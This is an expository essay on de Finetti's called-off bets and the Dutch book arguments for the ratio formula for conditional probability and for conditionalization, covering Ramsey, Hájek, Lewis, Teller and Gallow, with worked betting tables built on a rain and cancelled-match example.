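# De Finetti's called-off bets and the Dutch book for conditional probability

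## Betting prices and the meaning of a called-off bet

The conditional probability of a proposition A given a proposition E is the probability of A on the supposition that E is true. A doctor relies on one when she judges how likely a disease is given a positive test. Textbooks usually introduce the notion by the ratio formula:

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E), where P(E) is greater than zero.

Philosophers disagree about whether the ratio formula for conditional probability is a definition or a claim that could be wrong. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, reports that writers have typically taken it as a definition, while some, most prominently the philosopher Alan Hájek, regard conditional probability as a basic notion that the formula may not match. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) wanted to prove the formula. He took a person's degree of belief in a proposition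 to be the price at which that person would trade bets on it. He took their conditional degree of belief in A given E to be the price of a called-off bet, which is a bet on A that stands only if E is true and is otherwise refunded by the seller. The ratio formula then becomes a theorem about people whose prices do not expose them to a guaranteed loss. The philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller later extended the construction to bets made at different times, to argue that someone who learns E should adopt their earlier probabilities conditional on E as their new degrees of belief.

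### Betting prices and Dutch books

In *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad*, the Spanish translation of an essay he wrote in Italian, De Finetti (1931) imagines a person who has to run a betting bank. For each event, the person names a price p for a ticket that pays one lira if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The person must then sell or buy as many of these tickets at that price as the public wants. A ticket that pays ten lire costs ten times as much. The amount a bet pays if it wins is the stake, and a negative stake means that the person sells the bet instead of buying it. De Finetti defines the betting price p as that person's probability for the event. Odds of 3 to 2 on an event correspond to a price of 3/5, or 0.60, and odds of 1 to 4 on it correspond to a price of 0.20.

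De Finetti concedes that in a single bet, a person's love or fear of risk may push the price away from what the person believes. Attitudes to risk can distort the price less when a banker must buy or sell at the same price, because the public can sell to the banker if the price is too high and buy if it is too low.

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, reached the same basic idea independently in Cambridge, but worried more about how accurately bets measure belief. He thought betting was a basically sound but inexact method. An extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and offering a bet may change the opinion it was meant to measure. Small stakes reduce the first problem, but then people don't bother with the bet. Ramsey therefore replaced money with differences in how much the person values the outcomes. The examples below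 use dollars and assume that each dollar matters equally to the bettor.

Some sets of betting prices guarantee a loss whatever the facts turn out to be. William Talbott gives the simplest case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* supplement of 2008. A person has a price of 0.51 on both a proposition S and its negation, not-S. A bookmaker sells the person a one-dollar bet on each, for $1.02 in all. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the person gets back $1 and loses two cents. If both prices are 0.49, the bookmaker instead buys both bets from the person for $0.98 and collects $1, so the person again loses two cents. The person avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to exactly 1.

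A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the person's own prices but together certain to lose. De Finetti calls a person coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against that person's prices. If the prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*). Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

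A person who prices bets on S and not-S at $0.51 each need not lose money. They can decline to bet, and they would make two cents if a careless bookmaker bought both bets from them. Ramsey located the fault in choices that depend on how someone words the options. The two bets always pay one dollar in total, so a person who buys both for $1.02 is paying more for a dollar than anyone would if it were described plainly.

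### A bet with three outcomes

A called-off bet on A given E has three possible outcomes, instead of the two of an ordinary bet. The buyer wins if E and A are both true, loses if E is true and A is false, and gets the price back if E is false. De Finetti illustrated this with a football example in lectures he gave at Trieste in 1932. Two people bet on whether the home side will win and agree that a draw voids the bet. They are betting on the statement that if either team wins, it will be the home side.

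Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, translates the passage, which goes on to describe another wording of the bet. Suppose the two people had said instead that if one of the teams wins, the home side will not lose. This is the same bet, because "wins" and "does not lose" differ only when there is a draw, and a draw voids the bet. In general, if a bet on A is called off when E is false, it makes no difference whether A is true in those cases. This is why the ratio formula has "A and E" in the numerator rather than A alone.

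In the example used from here on, let E be "it rains" and A be "the match is cancelled". A person's betting prices are 0.4 for E and 0.1 for "A and E". If the person's prices are coherent, the price is 0.3 for rain with the match going ahead and 0.6 for no rain. The ratio of the price of "A and E" to the price of E is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Suppose for the moment that the person also prices the called-off bet on A given E at $0.25. The table shows what a buyer gains or loses on this bet and on two ordinary bets easily confused with it, all with a stake of $1.

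| What happens | Bet on "A and E", price $0.10 | Called-off bet on A given E, price $0.25 | Bet on "not-E or A", price $0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, match cancelled | +$0.90 | +$0.75 | +$0.30 |
| Rain, match goes ahead | −$0.10 | −$0.25 | −$0.70 |
| No rain | −$0.10 | $0 (refund) | +$0.30 |

Here E means that it rains and A means that the match is stopped. The bets differ on a dry day, when the bet on "A and E" loses, the bet on "not-E or A" wins, and the called-off bet is cancelled. The person's prices do not determine the probability of A, since a power failure could stop the match in fine weather, but that probability is not needed to price the called-off bet.

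### Four readings of "A given E"

"The probability of A given E" might mean any of four numbers, and much of the argument over de Finetti's theorem depends on distinguishing them.

Conditional probability might mean the ratio of two prices that the person has already named, which is 0.25 here. Calculating this ratio involves no further bet.

It might mean the price that the person would set today for the called-off bet. This is a new price, which the person could set at 0.25, 0.35, or anything else. De Finetti set out to prove that it should be 0.25.

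A third possible meaning is the price that the person would set for an ordinary bet on A after learning that it is raining. Ramsey distinguished this from the called-off price. He used "the degree of belief in p given q" to mean roughly the odds at which a person "would now bet on p", with the bet valid only if q is true. He denied that this was the belief the person would have, or even ought to have, in p after learning q, because the knowledge "might for psychological reasons profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs". Seeing the rain might make our bettor so gloomy that they would price a bet on cancellation at 0.60, but the called-off price they named yesterday would still have been 0.25.

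Ramsey's way of measuring the conditional belief makes the separation clear. A person chooses today between two packages. One pays $0.25 if it rains. The other pays $1 if it rains and the match is off, and nothing if it rains and the match goes ahead. If it stays dry, both packages pay the same amount, which can be any amount. If the person is indifferent between the packages, Ramsey divides the difference between $0.25 and nothing by the difference between $1 and nothing, and gets a degree of belief of 0.25 in A given E. The dry-day payment does not affect the choice because it is the same in both packages. The refund in a called-off bet has the same effect.

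Twelve pages later, though, Ramsey writes that after a person observes p, the new degree of belief in q should "obviously" equal the old degree of belief in q given p, but he offers no argument. Shafer (2018), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, finds the same gap in de Finetti, whose bets all take place before anyone learns anything and who asserted without argument that the price should stay the same afterwards. Shafer notes that de Finetti did grant that a person who learns E usually learns something else as well. Our bettor, for example, learns that it is raining by looking out of the window, and also sees how hard. Lewis and Teller tried to supply the missing argument for keeping the price the same.

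Finally, the phrase might mean the probability of the material conditional "not-E or A", the "if E then A" of elementary logic, which counts as true whenever E is false. Here that is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, nearly three times the ratio. The gap between the two numbers has a simple form:

P(not-E or A) − P(A and E)/P(E) = P(not-E) × [1 − P(A and E)/P(E)].

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The material conditional becomes a worse substitute as E becomes less likely. If the person had given rain a probability of 0.01, the material conditional would have had a probability of at least 0.99, even if they were quite sure that the match would go ahead in the rain.

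Easwaran doubts that a better account of "if" would do what the material conditional cannot. Given certain plausible principles about the logic of conditionals, only very simple sets of probabilities could satisfy the proposal that conditional probability is the probability of a conditional. Philosophers call these findings triviality results. Some philosophers still defend an interpretation of "if" that allows the identification, but they hope to use conditional probability to explain what "if" means, so they cannot also use "if" to explain conditional probability.

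### From De Moivre to de Finetti

The idea of deriving conditional probability from prices is much older than de Finetti. In the second edition of his *Doctrine of Chances*, in 1738, Abraham De Moivre stated what is now the product rule, P(A and E) = P(E) × P(A given E). He described P(A given E) as the probability that one event will have "when the first shall have been consider'd as having happen'd". Shafer reconstructs his argument in terms of tickets, which the match can illustrate. At a price of 0.4 on rain, a bettor can spend ten cents on a ticket that pays $0.25 if it rains. If it does rain, the bettor can spend the 25 cents on a one-dollar ticket on a cancellation, which then costs $0.25. The original ten cents has bought a dollar payable if it rains and the match is off, so ten cents is the price of "A and E".

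De Moivre's second purchase happens after the rain has started. His argument therefore uses the price of A once everyone knows E, and assumes that this price exists and is known in advance. Shafer thinks modern readers object even earlier, to the assumption that a gamble has a definite numerical value at all. De Finetti answered that objection by making each price a particular person's price. He also moved the second purchase to today. The person buys the rain ticket for ten cents and, at the same time, the called-off bet for 25. If it rains, the 25 cents from the rain ticket covers the cost of the called-off bet. If it stays dry, the seller refunds that cost. Either way the person is out ten cents, and collects a dollar if it rains and the match is off. This is the same result as in De Moivre's version, but nobody has to say in advance what a bet will cost tomorrow.

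De Finetti had the called-off bet by the age of 22. Baratgin found it in a seven-page typescript, dated 16 September 1928, among the papers that the University of Pittsburgh acquired. De Finetti's example there is someone who bets that "if I throw a coin, it will show head" and then never throws the coin. Read as a material conditional, the statement is true, since its "if" part is false. Yet the bettor plainly cannot claim the winnings. De Finetti concluded that logic needed a new kind of object, which he called a subordinate event and, in later work, a tri-event. It is true if E and A are both true, false if E is true and A is false, and void if E is false. (In 1928 his word for the third value was "insignificant"; by 1932 it was "indeterminate".)

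He also coded the three values as +1, −1 and 0, which match the gain, loss and refund on a bet at even odds. If a and e are the codes for A and E, the code for the tri-event is a × e × (1 + e) / 2. This equals a when E is true and 0 when E is false.

The tri-event helps explain the different numbers in the example. Its probability of being true is 0.1, of being false 0.3 and of being void 0.6. If void cases count as losses, the chance of winning is 0.1, the probability of "A and E". If they count as wins, it is 0.7, the probability of the material conditional, which de Finetti described as the statement that the tri-event is not false. If they are left out, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The typescript gives this last rule in general form: the probability of a tri-event is the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is true or false.

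However, a truth table cannot show that a person has to price the bet by that rule, and de Finetti knew it. He left conditional probability out of his 1931 essay, saying it was more delicate than people usually supposed. He admitted that he could define it as the ratio and the product rule would follow at once, but he thought the rule would then be only a disguised definition of a symbol. He promised instead a "direct psychological definition", in Baratgin's translation. With this definition, he said, the product rule and the ratio formula would follow from coherence.

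The two definitions give different results for a person who prices the called-off bet on the match at $0.35 and the other two bets at $0.40 and $0.10. If conditional probability is the ratio by definition, this person's conditional probability is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, and the $0.35 price measures something else. If it is the price of the called-off bet, it is 0.35, and we can ask whether the three prices together expose the person to a sure loss. De Finetti (1937) published his proof that they do in *La prévision*, though Baratgin found a version of it among the drafts of 1928.

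## De Finetti's proof and the objections to it

At a called-off price of $0.35, the bettor in the match example will lose four cents per dollar staked if an opponent picks the right bets. In his 1937 proof, de Finetti wrote down a bettor's gain in each outcome and asked when an opponent can make all the gains negative.

### The proof

Let p' be the price of "A and E", p'' the price of E, and p the price of the called-off bet on A given E. The opponent chooses the stakes S', S'' and S for these three bets, any of which may be negative. The person's total gain is then one of three amounts:

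- if E and A are both true, G1 = (1 − p')S' + (1 − p'')S'' + (1 − p)S
- if E is true and A is false, G2 = −p'S' + (1 − p'')S'' − pS
- if E is false, G3 = −p'S' − p''S''

The refund is why S is missing from the last line.

The opponent would like to fix the three gains first, at minus one dollar each, say, and then find stakes that produce them. This is always possible if the determinant of the system, a number calculated from the nine coefficients, is not zero. Subtracting the second row of coefficients from the first, and the third from the second, leaves the determinant unchanged and gives the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, −p) and (−p', −p'', 0). The determinant is therefore

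p' − p·p''.

If this is not zero, some choice of stakes makes the person lose in every outcome. A coherent person must therefore have p' = p·p'', which is the product rule. When p'' is greater than zero, dividing by it gives the ratio formula.

With stakes S' = −1, S'' = p and S = 1, all three gains equal p' − p·p'', so the proof doesn't need determinants. If this number is negative, the person loses that amount whatever happens. If it is positive, the opponent can guarantee that the person loses the same amount by reversing the sign of every stake.

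Suppose the person in the running example prices the called-off bet at $0.50. They sell a $1 bet on "A and E" for $0.10, buy a $0.50 bet on E for $0.20, and buy the $1 called-off bet for $0.50.

| What happens | Sells $1 bet on "A and E" | Buys $0.50 bet on E | Buys $1 called-off bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, match cancelled | −$0.90 | +$0.30 | +$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Rain, match goes ahead | +$0.10 | +$0.30 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
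| No rain | +$0.10 | −$0.20 | $0 (refund) | −$0.10 |

A price below $0.25 also guarantees a loss. At $0.20, the person buys the bet on "A and E", sells a bet that pays $0.20 if E occurs for $0.08, sells the called-off bet, and loses two cents in every outcome.

Building the called-off bet out of ordinary bets makes it easier to see why 0.25 is the right price. The person buys a $1 bet on "A and E" for $0.10 and a $0.25 bet on "not-E" for $0.15, since their price for no rain is 0.6. Together the two bets cost $0.25. They pay $1 if it rains and the match is off, nothing if it rains and the match goes ahead, and $0.25 if it stays dry. A called-off bet bought for $0.25 pays the same in each case, because its refund when it stays dry equals the payout on "not-E".

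For a called-off bet at any other price p, the matching pair of tickets costs p' + p(1 − p''), which equals p only when p' = p·p''. At a called-off price of $0.50, the matching pair costs $0.10 + $0.30 = $0.40. The person is paying $0.50 for the bet but would sell the equivalent pair of tickets for $0.40, and the difference is the $0.10 in the table.

De Finetti claimed that the product rule is sufficient as well as necessary. We can check this in the example by weighting the three outcomes by their prices, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The called-off bet at $0.25 then has an average gain of 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0 = 0, and so do the two ordinary bets. Any combination of the three also averages zero, so it cannot lose in every outcome. This argument requires that no weight be negative, so the product rule is sufficient only when the prices also lie between 0 and 1. For example, prices of 0.80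 for "A and E", 0.40 for E and 2.00 for the called-off bet satisfy the product rule, but a person who buys the first bet and sells the second loses at least 40 cents.

An opponent who reversed all three stakes in the table would guarantee the person a gain of ten cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". The worry is that if a possible sure loss counts against incoherent prices, a possible sure gain should count in their favour. Hájek answers by letting people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent person can then also make a sure gain, by buying tickets below their own price, so incoherence brings no special advantage.

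### Bets taken singly and together

The person in the table finds each of the three bets acceptable. The loss appears only when we add the bets up, which assumes that a collection of bets is worth the sum of their separate values. Hájek's survey *Dutch Book Arguments* calls this the package principle and names the philosophers Frederic Schick and Patrick Maher among those who reject it.

Hájek describes two ways in which the value of a pair of bets can differ from the sum of their separate values. First, suppose someone is stranded and needs a bus ticket that costs more than either bet would pay, but less than both would pay together. Each bet alone is worth little to them, but the pair is worth a lot. Second, placing one bet can change the value of another. Suppose a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics.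 Once he has bet on Labour, a bet on her good mood looks worse than it did by itself.

Hájek argues that setting such cases aside would make the Dutch book theorem false, because a person's only incoherent prices might be for the propositions where bets interfere. He also thinks a defender of the proof should not settle for a conclusion that exempts those propositions, since incoherence is supposed to be irrational wherever it occurs.

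The best reply begins with Ramsey's remark about choices that depend on how the options are worded. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed it into the view that the sure loss only illustrates a fault that exists before anyone bets. Armendt, quoted by Hájek, describes the fault as giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing". People who reject the package principle answer that they have not done this, because they never agreed that two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate prices.

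But this answer is harder to defend for the called-off bet than for bets in general. The tickets on "A and E" and on "not-E" never both pay, so their prizes cannot combine to buy a bus ticket. Someone who values the pair at 50 cents and the tickets separately at 10 and 30 cents has to explain why owning a ticket that pays only on dry days makes a ticket that pays only on wet days worth more. There could be a reason, as there is for the man with the irritable wife, but without one the two valuations conflict.

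The philosopher David Christensen tries to remove the exceptions by starting with what he calls simple agents, who value only money and value every dollar equally. He argues that if a simple agent's degrees of belief sanction as fair a set of bets that is logically certain to lose, those degrees of belief are defective, and would be just as defective in someone with more complicated tastes. The philosopher Susan Vineberg objects that "sanction as fair" is vague, and that making it precise turns the argument back into one about preferences. Her objection seems partly right, because the argument needs an added principle for combining bets. Valuing every dollar equally doesn't by itself determine what two uncertain prizes are worth together.

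De Finetti's betting bank has such a principle built into its rules, because a banker who has to trade with all comers has every reason to post prices that are safe in combination. But a person forced to name prices may not name the ones that match their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Their evidence might support being about half confident, but a price of 0.5 exposes them to a sure loss either way, while a price of 0 or 1 has a chance of being right.

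### Prices and beliefs

The proof is about prices, so it applies to belief only if prices measure belief. They may not if, for example, money matters more to the bettor in some outcomes than in others.

Suppose the person's degrees of belief in the three outcomes are still 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but a dollar is worth twice as much to them if it rains, because they will need a taxi. A dollar received for certain is then worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 on average, and a dollar received only if it rains is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average. The person's price for E is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57, although their degree of belief is 0.4. Their price for "A and E" is 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14, instead of 0.1.

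The called-off price is still 0.25. Money changes hands on that bet only when it rains, so the doubling applies equally to the buyer's possible gain and loss. In this case the called-off bet measures conditional belief accurately, but the prices of both ordinary bets differ from the buyer's actual degrees of belief.

The result changes if a dollar doubles in value only when it rains and the match is off, perhaps because the club pays for the taxi after a completed match. The person will now pay up to the price p at which 0.1 × 2 × (1 − p) equals 0.3 × p, so their called-off price is 0.40. Their prices for E and "A and E" become about 0.45 and 0.18. These three prices obey the product rule, so nobody can make a Dutch book against the person. Yet their conditional degree of belief is 0.25, not 0.40, so a set of coherent prices can systematically misrepresent a person's degrees of belief.

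Hájek's survey gives a stranger example, adapted from the philosopher Colin Howson. You may think it unlikely that you would ever know the CIA was spying on you, given that it was, because the agency is good at hiding. But you would pay a lot for a bet that you will know it, called off if they are not spying, because by the time anyone can establish that the bet stands, you will know. The same problem affects ordinary bets. If a ticket on "they are spying on me" pays only once somebody finds out, it is worth about as much as a ticket on "they are spying on me and I know it", so the ratio of the two prices is also close to 1. The prices can therefore be consistent with one another while your conditional belief stays low.

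Ramsey's units of value would resolve the taxi example, but Hájek points out that such units are usually defined through a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they were maximizing expected value with some set of probabilities. A theorem of that kind already provides an argument that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms, so the Dutch book argument adds little.

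### When the price of E is zero

If p'' = 0, the product rule reduces to p' = 0 and puts no limit on p. The person could offer $3 for a called-off bet that pays at most $1. They would lose money if E is true. If E is false, the seller refunds the $3 and the two ordinary bets cost nothing because both are priced at zero, so no combination of the three bets loses in every outcome.

Prices of zero matter because propositions that could be true can have them. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, takes an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Someone picks a point at random from the surface of a perfect sphere, with equal areas equally likely. The point could lie on the equator, but the probability that it does is zero because the equator has no area. The probability that the point lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, is surely one half,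 but the ratio formula gives 0/0.

No assignment of prices would avoid such cases. At most ten mutually exclusive propositions can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so those with positive probability can be put in a numbered list. There are too many circles of latitude for any such list, so almost all of them must have probability zero or no probability at all. Some philosophers would give them infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Hájek objects that nobody can specify which infinitesimal they mean.

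Another suggestion is to take thinner and thinner strips around the equator and see what the ratio approaches. But strips that are wider in the west than in the east also shrink to the equator, and they can give an answer above one half. To choose the even strips, we need an independent reason to think they give the right conditional probability.

Hájek concludes that the ratio formula is an analysis of conditional probability, and a poor one. A definition merely introduces a symbol, but an analysis is meant to capture a concept people already have, so it can be wrong. People judged how likely one thing was given another long before anyone wrote down a ratio. Hájek compares the truth table for the material conditional, which defines a logical symbol but leaves open whether that symbol means the same as the English "if". He thinks it beyond serious dispute that the probability of Z given Z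 is 1 unless Z is a contradiction, even if a person has come to reject Z. Someone who learns that a die landed odd gives zero probability to its having landed even, but their probability that it landed even given that it landed even should still be 1.

Easwaran denies this last claim. He sees no clear meaning in a conditional probability whose condition the person has already ruled out. An ordinary "if" also seems out of place there. We can say "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy then someone else did" because we allow that we might be mistaken about Oswald. The number also has no use, since nobody will update on a result they have eliminated or weigh the consequences of an act they did not perform.

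The reply works better for the die than for the equator, because nobody has ruled out that the random point lies on the equator, and someone might find that it does. Easwaran himself finds one family of Hájek's cases quite convincing, and he devotes most of his chapter to rival mathematical accounts of conditions with probability zero. Some start from conditional probability. Others, following the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, derive it almost entirely from unconditional probabilities by treating the condition as one possible result of an experiment.

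### A stricter test of coherence

A price of $0.80 for the called-off bet on Z given Z looks like a mistake, but de Finetti's original test does not always detect it. The seller of a $1 bet collects $0.80 and pays out $1 if Z is true, losing $0.20. If Z is false, the seller returns the $0.80 and breaks even. This is a weak Dutch book because the seller can lose and can never gain, but does not lose in every outcome.

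We could declare all weak Dutch books irrational. The philosopher Abner Shimony argued in 1955 for a requirement of this kind, now known as strict coherence. It would remove the difficulty about zero by forbidding a price of zero on anything possible, since a person with a zero price for E would give away a ticket on E, and so could lose money but never gain any. Hájek notes in his survey that this person can easily reply that they are certain E is false, so the possible loss does not trouble them. Strict coherence would also forbid a uniform probability over the sphere, because it assigns zero to the equator.

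*Interpreting connexive principles in coherence-based probability logic* (Pfeifer and Sanfilippo, 2021) sets out a more moderate test for conditional bets. For any finite selection of a person's bets, at any stakes, the test ignores the outcomes in which every selected bet is called off. The person is coherent if no such selection produces a loss in all the remaining outcomes or a profit in all of them. The selection can be a single called-off bet.

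For a bet on Z given Z at price x with stake S, only the outcome in which Z is true counts, and the gain there is S(1 − x). Unless x = 1, some choice of S makes this a loss, so 1 is the only coherent price. The $3 bet also fails, because its buyer loses at least $2 whenever it stands. A free ticket on E passes, because an ordinary bet always stands and its giver breaks even when E is false.

The test does not settle every price that the product rule leaves open. A called-off bet on the western hemisphere given the equator can, on its own, have any price from 0 to 1. But the prices for west and east given the equator must add up to 1, ignoring the two boundary points, or a person who trades both bets will lose whenever the bets are not called off. Someone who sees no difference between the two halves must therefore price each at 0.50. Coherence and symmetry together give Hájek's answer without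 dividing by zero or choosing strips.

All this counts against defining conditional probability as the ratio, because a called-off price can exist, and be coherent or incoherent, where the ratio has no value. Pfeifer and Sanfilippo therefore treat conditional probability as a basic notion that requires only that the condition be logically possible. Easwaran's objection about the die is compatible with this, because the test determines what a price for Z given Z must be if a person names one, but does not require anyone to name a price on a condition they have ruled out.

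You can also price a called-off bet without first pricing the ordinary bets. Hájek's simplest example is a coin that you believe to be fair. The probability that it lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is one half, even if you have no idea who Joe is and haven't assigned any probability to his tossing it. You could pay $0.50 for the called-off bet and decline to price a bet on the toss. If you later named prices for "Joe tosses it" and "Joe tosses it and it lands heads", the three-bet argument would apply and the three prices would have to be consistent. Hájek therefore describes the ratio as a constraint that applies whenever both probabilities have definite values and the condition's probability is not zero.

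He goes further and treats unconditional probability as a special case of conditional probability. De Finetti later wrote, similarly, that every evaluation of probability is conditional on the person's state of information and even on their psychology. Easwaran objects that such background is not a condition in the relevant sense, because a person's psychology is not a proposition they could learn or bet on. The betting argument requires only a called-off price that the person can name independently. It doesn't need the stronger thesis, and the price of an ordinary ticket on rain can be just as basic.

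## The Lewis and Teller argument for changing beliefs by conditionalization

De Finetti's proof fixes today's price for the called-off bet, but not the price of an ordinary bet on A tomorrow, after the person learns that E is true. In the match example, the called-off bet costs $0.25 today. Suppose it then rains, and the person prices a bet on cancellation at $0.15. Their old prices were coherent, and their new ones are too if they price a bet on the match going ahead at $0.85.

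The rule of conditionalization forbids this change. It requires a person who learns E and nothing more to adopt their old P(A given E), here 0.25, as their new degree of belief in A. As Shafer complains, de Finetti gave no argument for it. The philosopher Ian Hacking concluded in 1967 that no Dutch book could supply one, because someone who breaks the rule can still have coherent prices at every moment. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* partly agrees, conceding that a person who has already learned E can choose new prices however they like without exposing themselves to a Dutch book.

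David Lewis got around this by letting the bookmaker trade with the person on two dates, and by having the person decide beforehand how they would respond to the evidence. He wrote up the argument in 1972 as a course handout. According to the introduction he later added to Lewis's *Why conditionalize?*, he thought the argument was already well known, but he could not find it in print and had to reconstruct it. He showed the handout to Paul Teller, who published the argument in 1973 with full credit to Lewis. The handout appeared in print only in 1999. Philosophers call this kind of Dutch book diachronic, because its bets take place at different times, and call de Finetti's synchronic.

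### The bets

Suppose the person plans to price A at 0.15 if they learn that it is raining, and the bookmaker knows this. Before either of them knows the weather, the person buys three bets at their own prices:

- $1 if "A and E", for $0.10
- $0.25 if not-E, for $0.15
- $0.10 if E, for $0.04

If it rains, the bookmaker buys a $1 bet on A from the person for $0.15. If it stays dry, they make no further trade.

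| What happens | $1 if "A and E" | $0.25 if not-E | $0.10 if E | Sells $1 bet on A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, match cancelled | +$0.90 | −$0.15 | +$0.06 | −$0.85 | −$0.04 |
| Rain, match goes ahead | −$0.10 | −$0.15 | +$0.06 | +$0.15 | −$0.04 |
| No rain | −$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.04 | no bet | −$0.04 |

The first two bets together reproduce the called-off bet at $0.25, as in de Finetti's proof. If it rains, the person therefore owns a bet on A that cost 25 cents and sells an identical one for 15 cents, losing ten cents whether or not the match goes ahead. The third bet costs four cents and pays ten cents if it rains, so the person loses four cents overall in any weather.

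The same construction works for any planned price q lower than c, the old P(A given E). The third bet then has a stake of c − q, and the person loses (c − q) × P(E) in every outcome. If q is higher than c, the bookmaker reverses all the trades, and the person loses (q − c) × P(E).

Lewis's version leaves out the third bet. The person then loses ten cents if it rains and breaks even if it doesn't, which makes it a weak Dutch book. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, credits Teller with the version that loses money in every outcome. The difference matters little as long as E, here rain, has a positive price. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.4 will pay four cents for a ticket that pays ten cents if it rains, and will then lose four cents whether it rains or not.

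### What the person might learn

A person can lose money for certain on bets made at different times without having done anything wrong. Gallow describes someone who pays $0.60 for a $1 bet on a proposition, then gets evidence against it and lowers their price to $0.40. They now pay $0.60 for a $1 bet on its negation, so they have spent $1.20 on two bets that together pay exactly $1. Nobody could have predicted this loss, because the evidence might have raised their price instead. A diachronic Dutch book requires a betting strategy that costs the person money after some possible evidence and never makes them money, whatever they learn. The bookmaker has to know in advance what the person might learn to design this strategy.

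The bookmaker must also know no more than the bettor. Someone who had already seen a reliable forecast of rain could buy bets on rain from the bettor at $0.40 and make $0.60 on each, however the bettor planned to update. Gallow remarks that being a victim of insider trading does not make someone irrational.

Lewis satisfies both conditions with an evidence partition, a list of propositions that describe in full detail every course of experience the person might undergo. Exactly one of the propositions is true, and the person and the bookmaker both learn which. "It rains" and "it stays dry" form such a list if the person will learn which is true and nothing else relevant.

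The strategy fails for a proposition that could be true without the bettor finding out. Suppose the bettor might sleep through the rain. If that happens and the bookmaker buys the second bet, the bookmaker is exploiting information that the bettor lacks. If the bookmaker doesn't buy it, the bettor still holds the called-off bet, which wins 75 cents if the match is cancelled.

It also fails when the person learns E along with something more specific. Say the bettor will see how hard it is raining, and their prices are 0.30 for drizzle and 0.10 for a downpour. Their prices for a cancelled match with drizzle and a cancelled match with a downpour are 0.03 and 0.07, which add up to the 0.10 for "A and E". A bettor who conditionalizes will move to 0.03/0.30 = 0.10 after drizzle or 0.07/0.10 = 0.70 after a downpour, and never to the called-off price of 0.25. After drizzle, the bookmaker can buy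 back the called-off bet for 15 cents less than the bettor paid, but after a downpour, buying it back costs 45 cents more. The bettor therefore faces no sure loss. This is the right result, because conditionalization applies to the most detailed proposition a person learns.

### When possible evidence overlaps

Even conditionalizers can lose money for certain if two things they might learn are compatible with each other. In Gallow's example, a participant in a psychology experiment is about to enter a room that contains either a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and she gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. She will see only the object's colour if the room is lit, and feel only its shape if it is dark. A truthful friend has told her that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical.

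If she learns that it is green, she rules out the blue sphere, and if she learns that it is spherical, she rules out the green cube. Either way, conditionalization raises her price for the green sphere to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a $6 bet on the green sphere from her for $2 before she goes in and sell it back to her for $3 when she comes out, so she loses a dollar whatever happens.

If the friend had said she would learn either "green" or "blue", her possible evidence would have formed a partition, and by Lewis's argument she would have had to move to 1/2 on learning "green". Gallow concludes that anyone who treats a sure loss as irrational must accept that the right response to "green" depends on what else the person might have learned. Under conditionalization, as philosophers usually understand it, the response depends only on the person's earlier beliefs and the evidence. He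 therefore thinks people who accept conditionalization as a general rule cannot use the Dutch book to defend it.

One reply is that the participant learns more than "it is green". She learns "I learn that it is green", which excludes "I learn that it is spherical". Suppose that if the object is a green sphere, she is equally likely to learn its colour or its shape. Then "green sphere, and I learn that it is green" has probability 1/6, and "green cube, and I learn that it is green" has probability 1/3. When she learns that the object is green, she should give the green sphere a probability of (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3. Her price is unchanged, so the bookmaker makes nothing.

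Gallow answers that people do not always know exactly what their evidence is. He borrows an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which someone glimpses the hand of a distant, unmarked clock. They learn that the hand lies within some range, but may not be able to tell exactly which range. The reply he is answering still seems right about the experiment, because a participant who has just seen a green surface knows that she saw it, but the clock is a harder case. Lewis avoids such cases only by assuming, in words Gallow quotes, a "superhuman subject who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence".

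### The converse result

Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that if a person's prices obey the probability axioms and they conditionalize on an evidence partition, no bookmaker who knows no more than they do can make a diachronic Dutch book against them. The Dutch book argument for conditionalization depends on this result, because it would give little reason to follow the rule if people who followed it were equally exposed to Dutch books.

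The match example shows why. Suppose the person plans to sell the bet on A for $0.25 if it rains. The planned sale's average gain, weighted by today's prices for the three outcomes, is 0.1 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0 = 0. Every bet they make today also averages zero, so any combination of these bets with the planned sale does too. Such a combination cannot lose in one outcome without winning in another.

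If the planned price is $0.15, the average is 0.1 × (−0.85) + 0.3 × 0.15 = −$0.04, which is the loss in the table. So the planned sale already loses money on average at the person's current prices, and the other three bets only make that loss certain.

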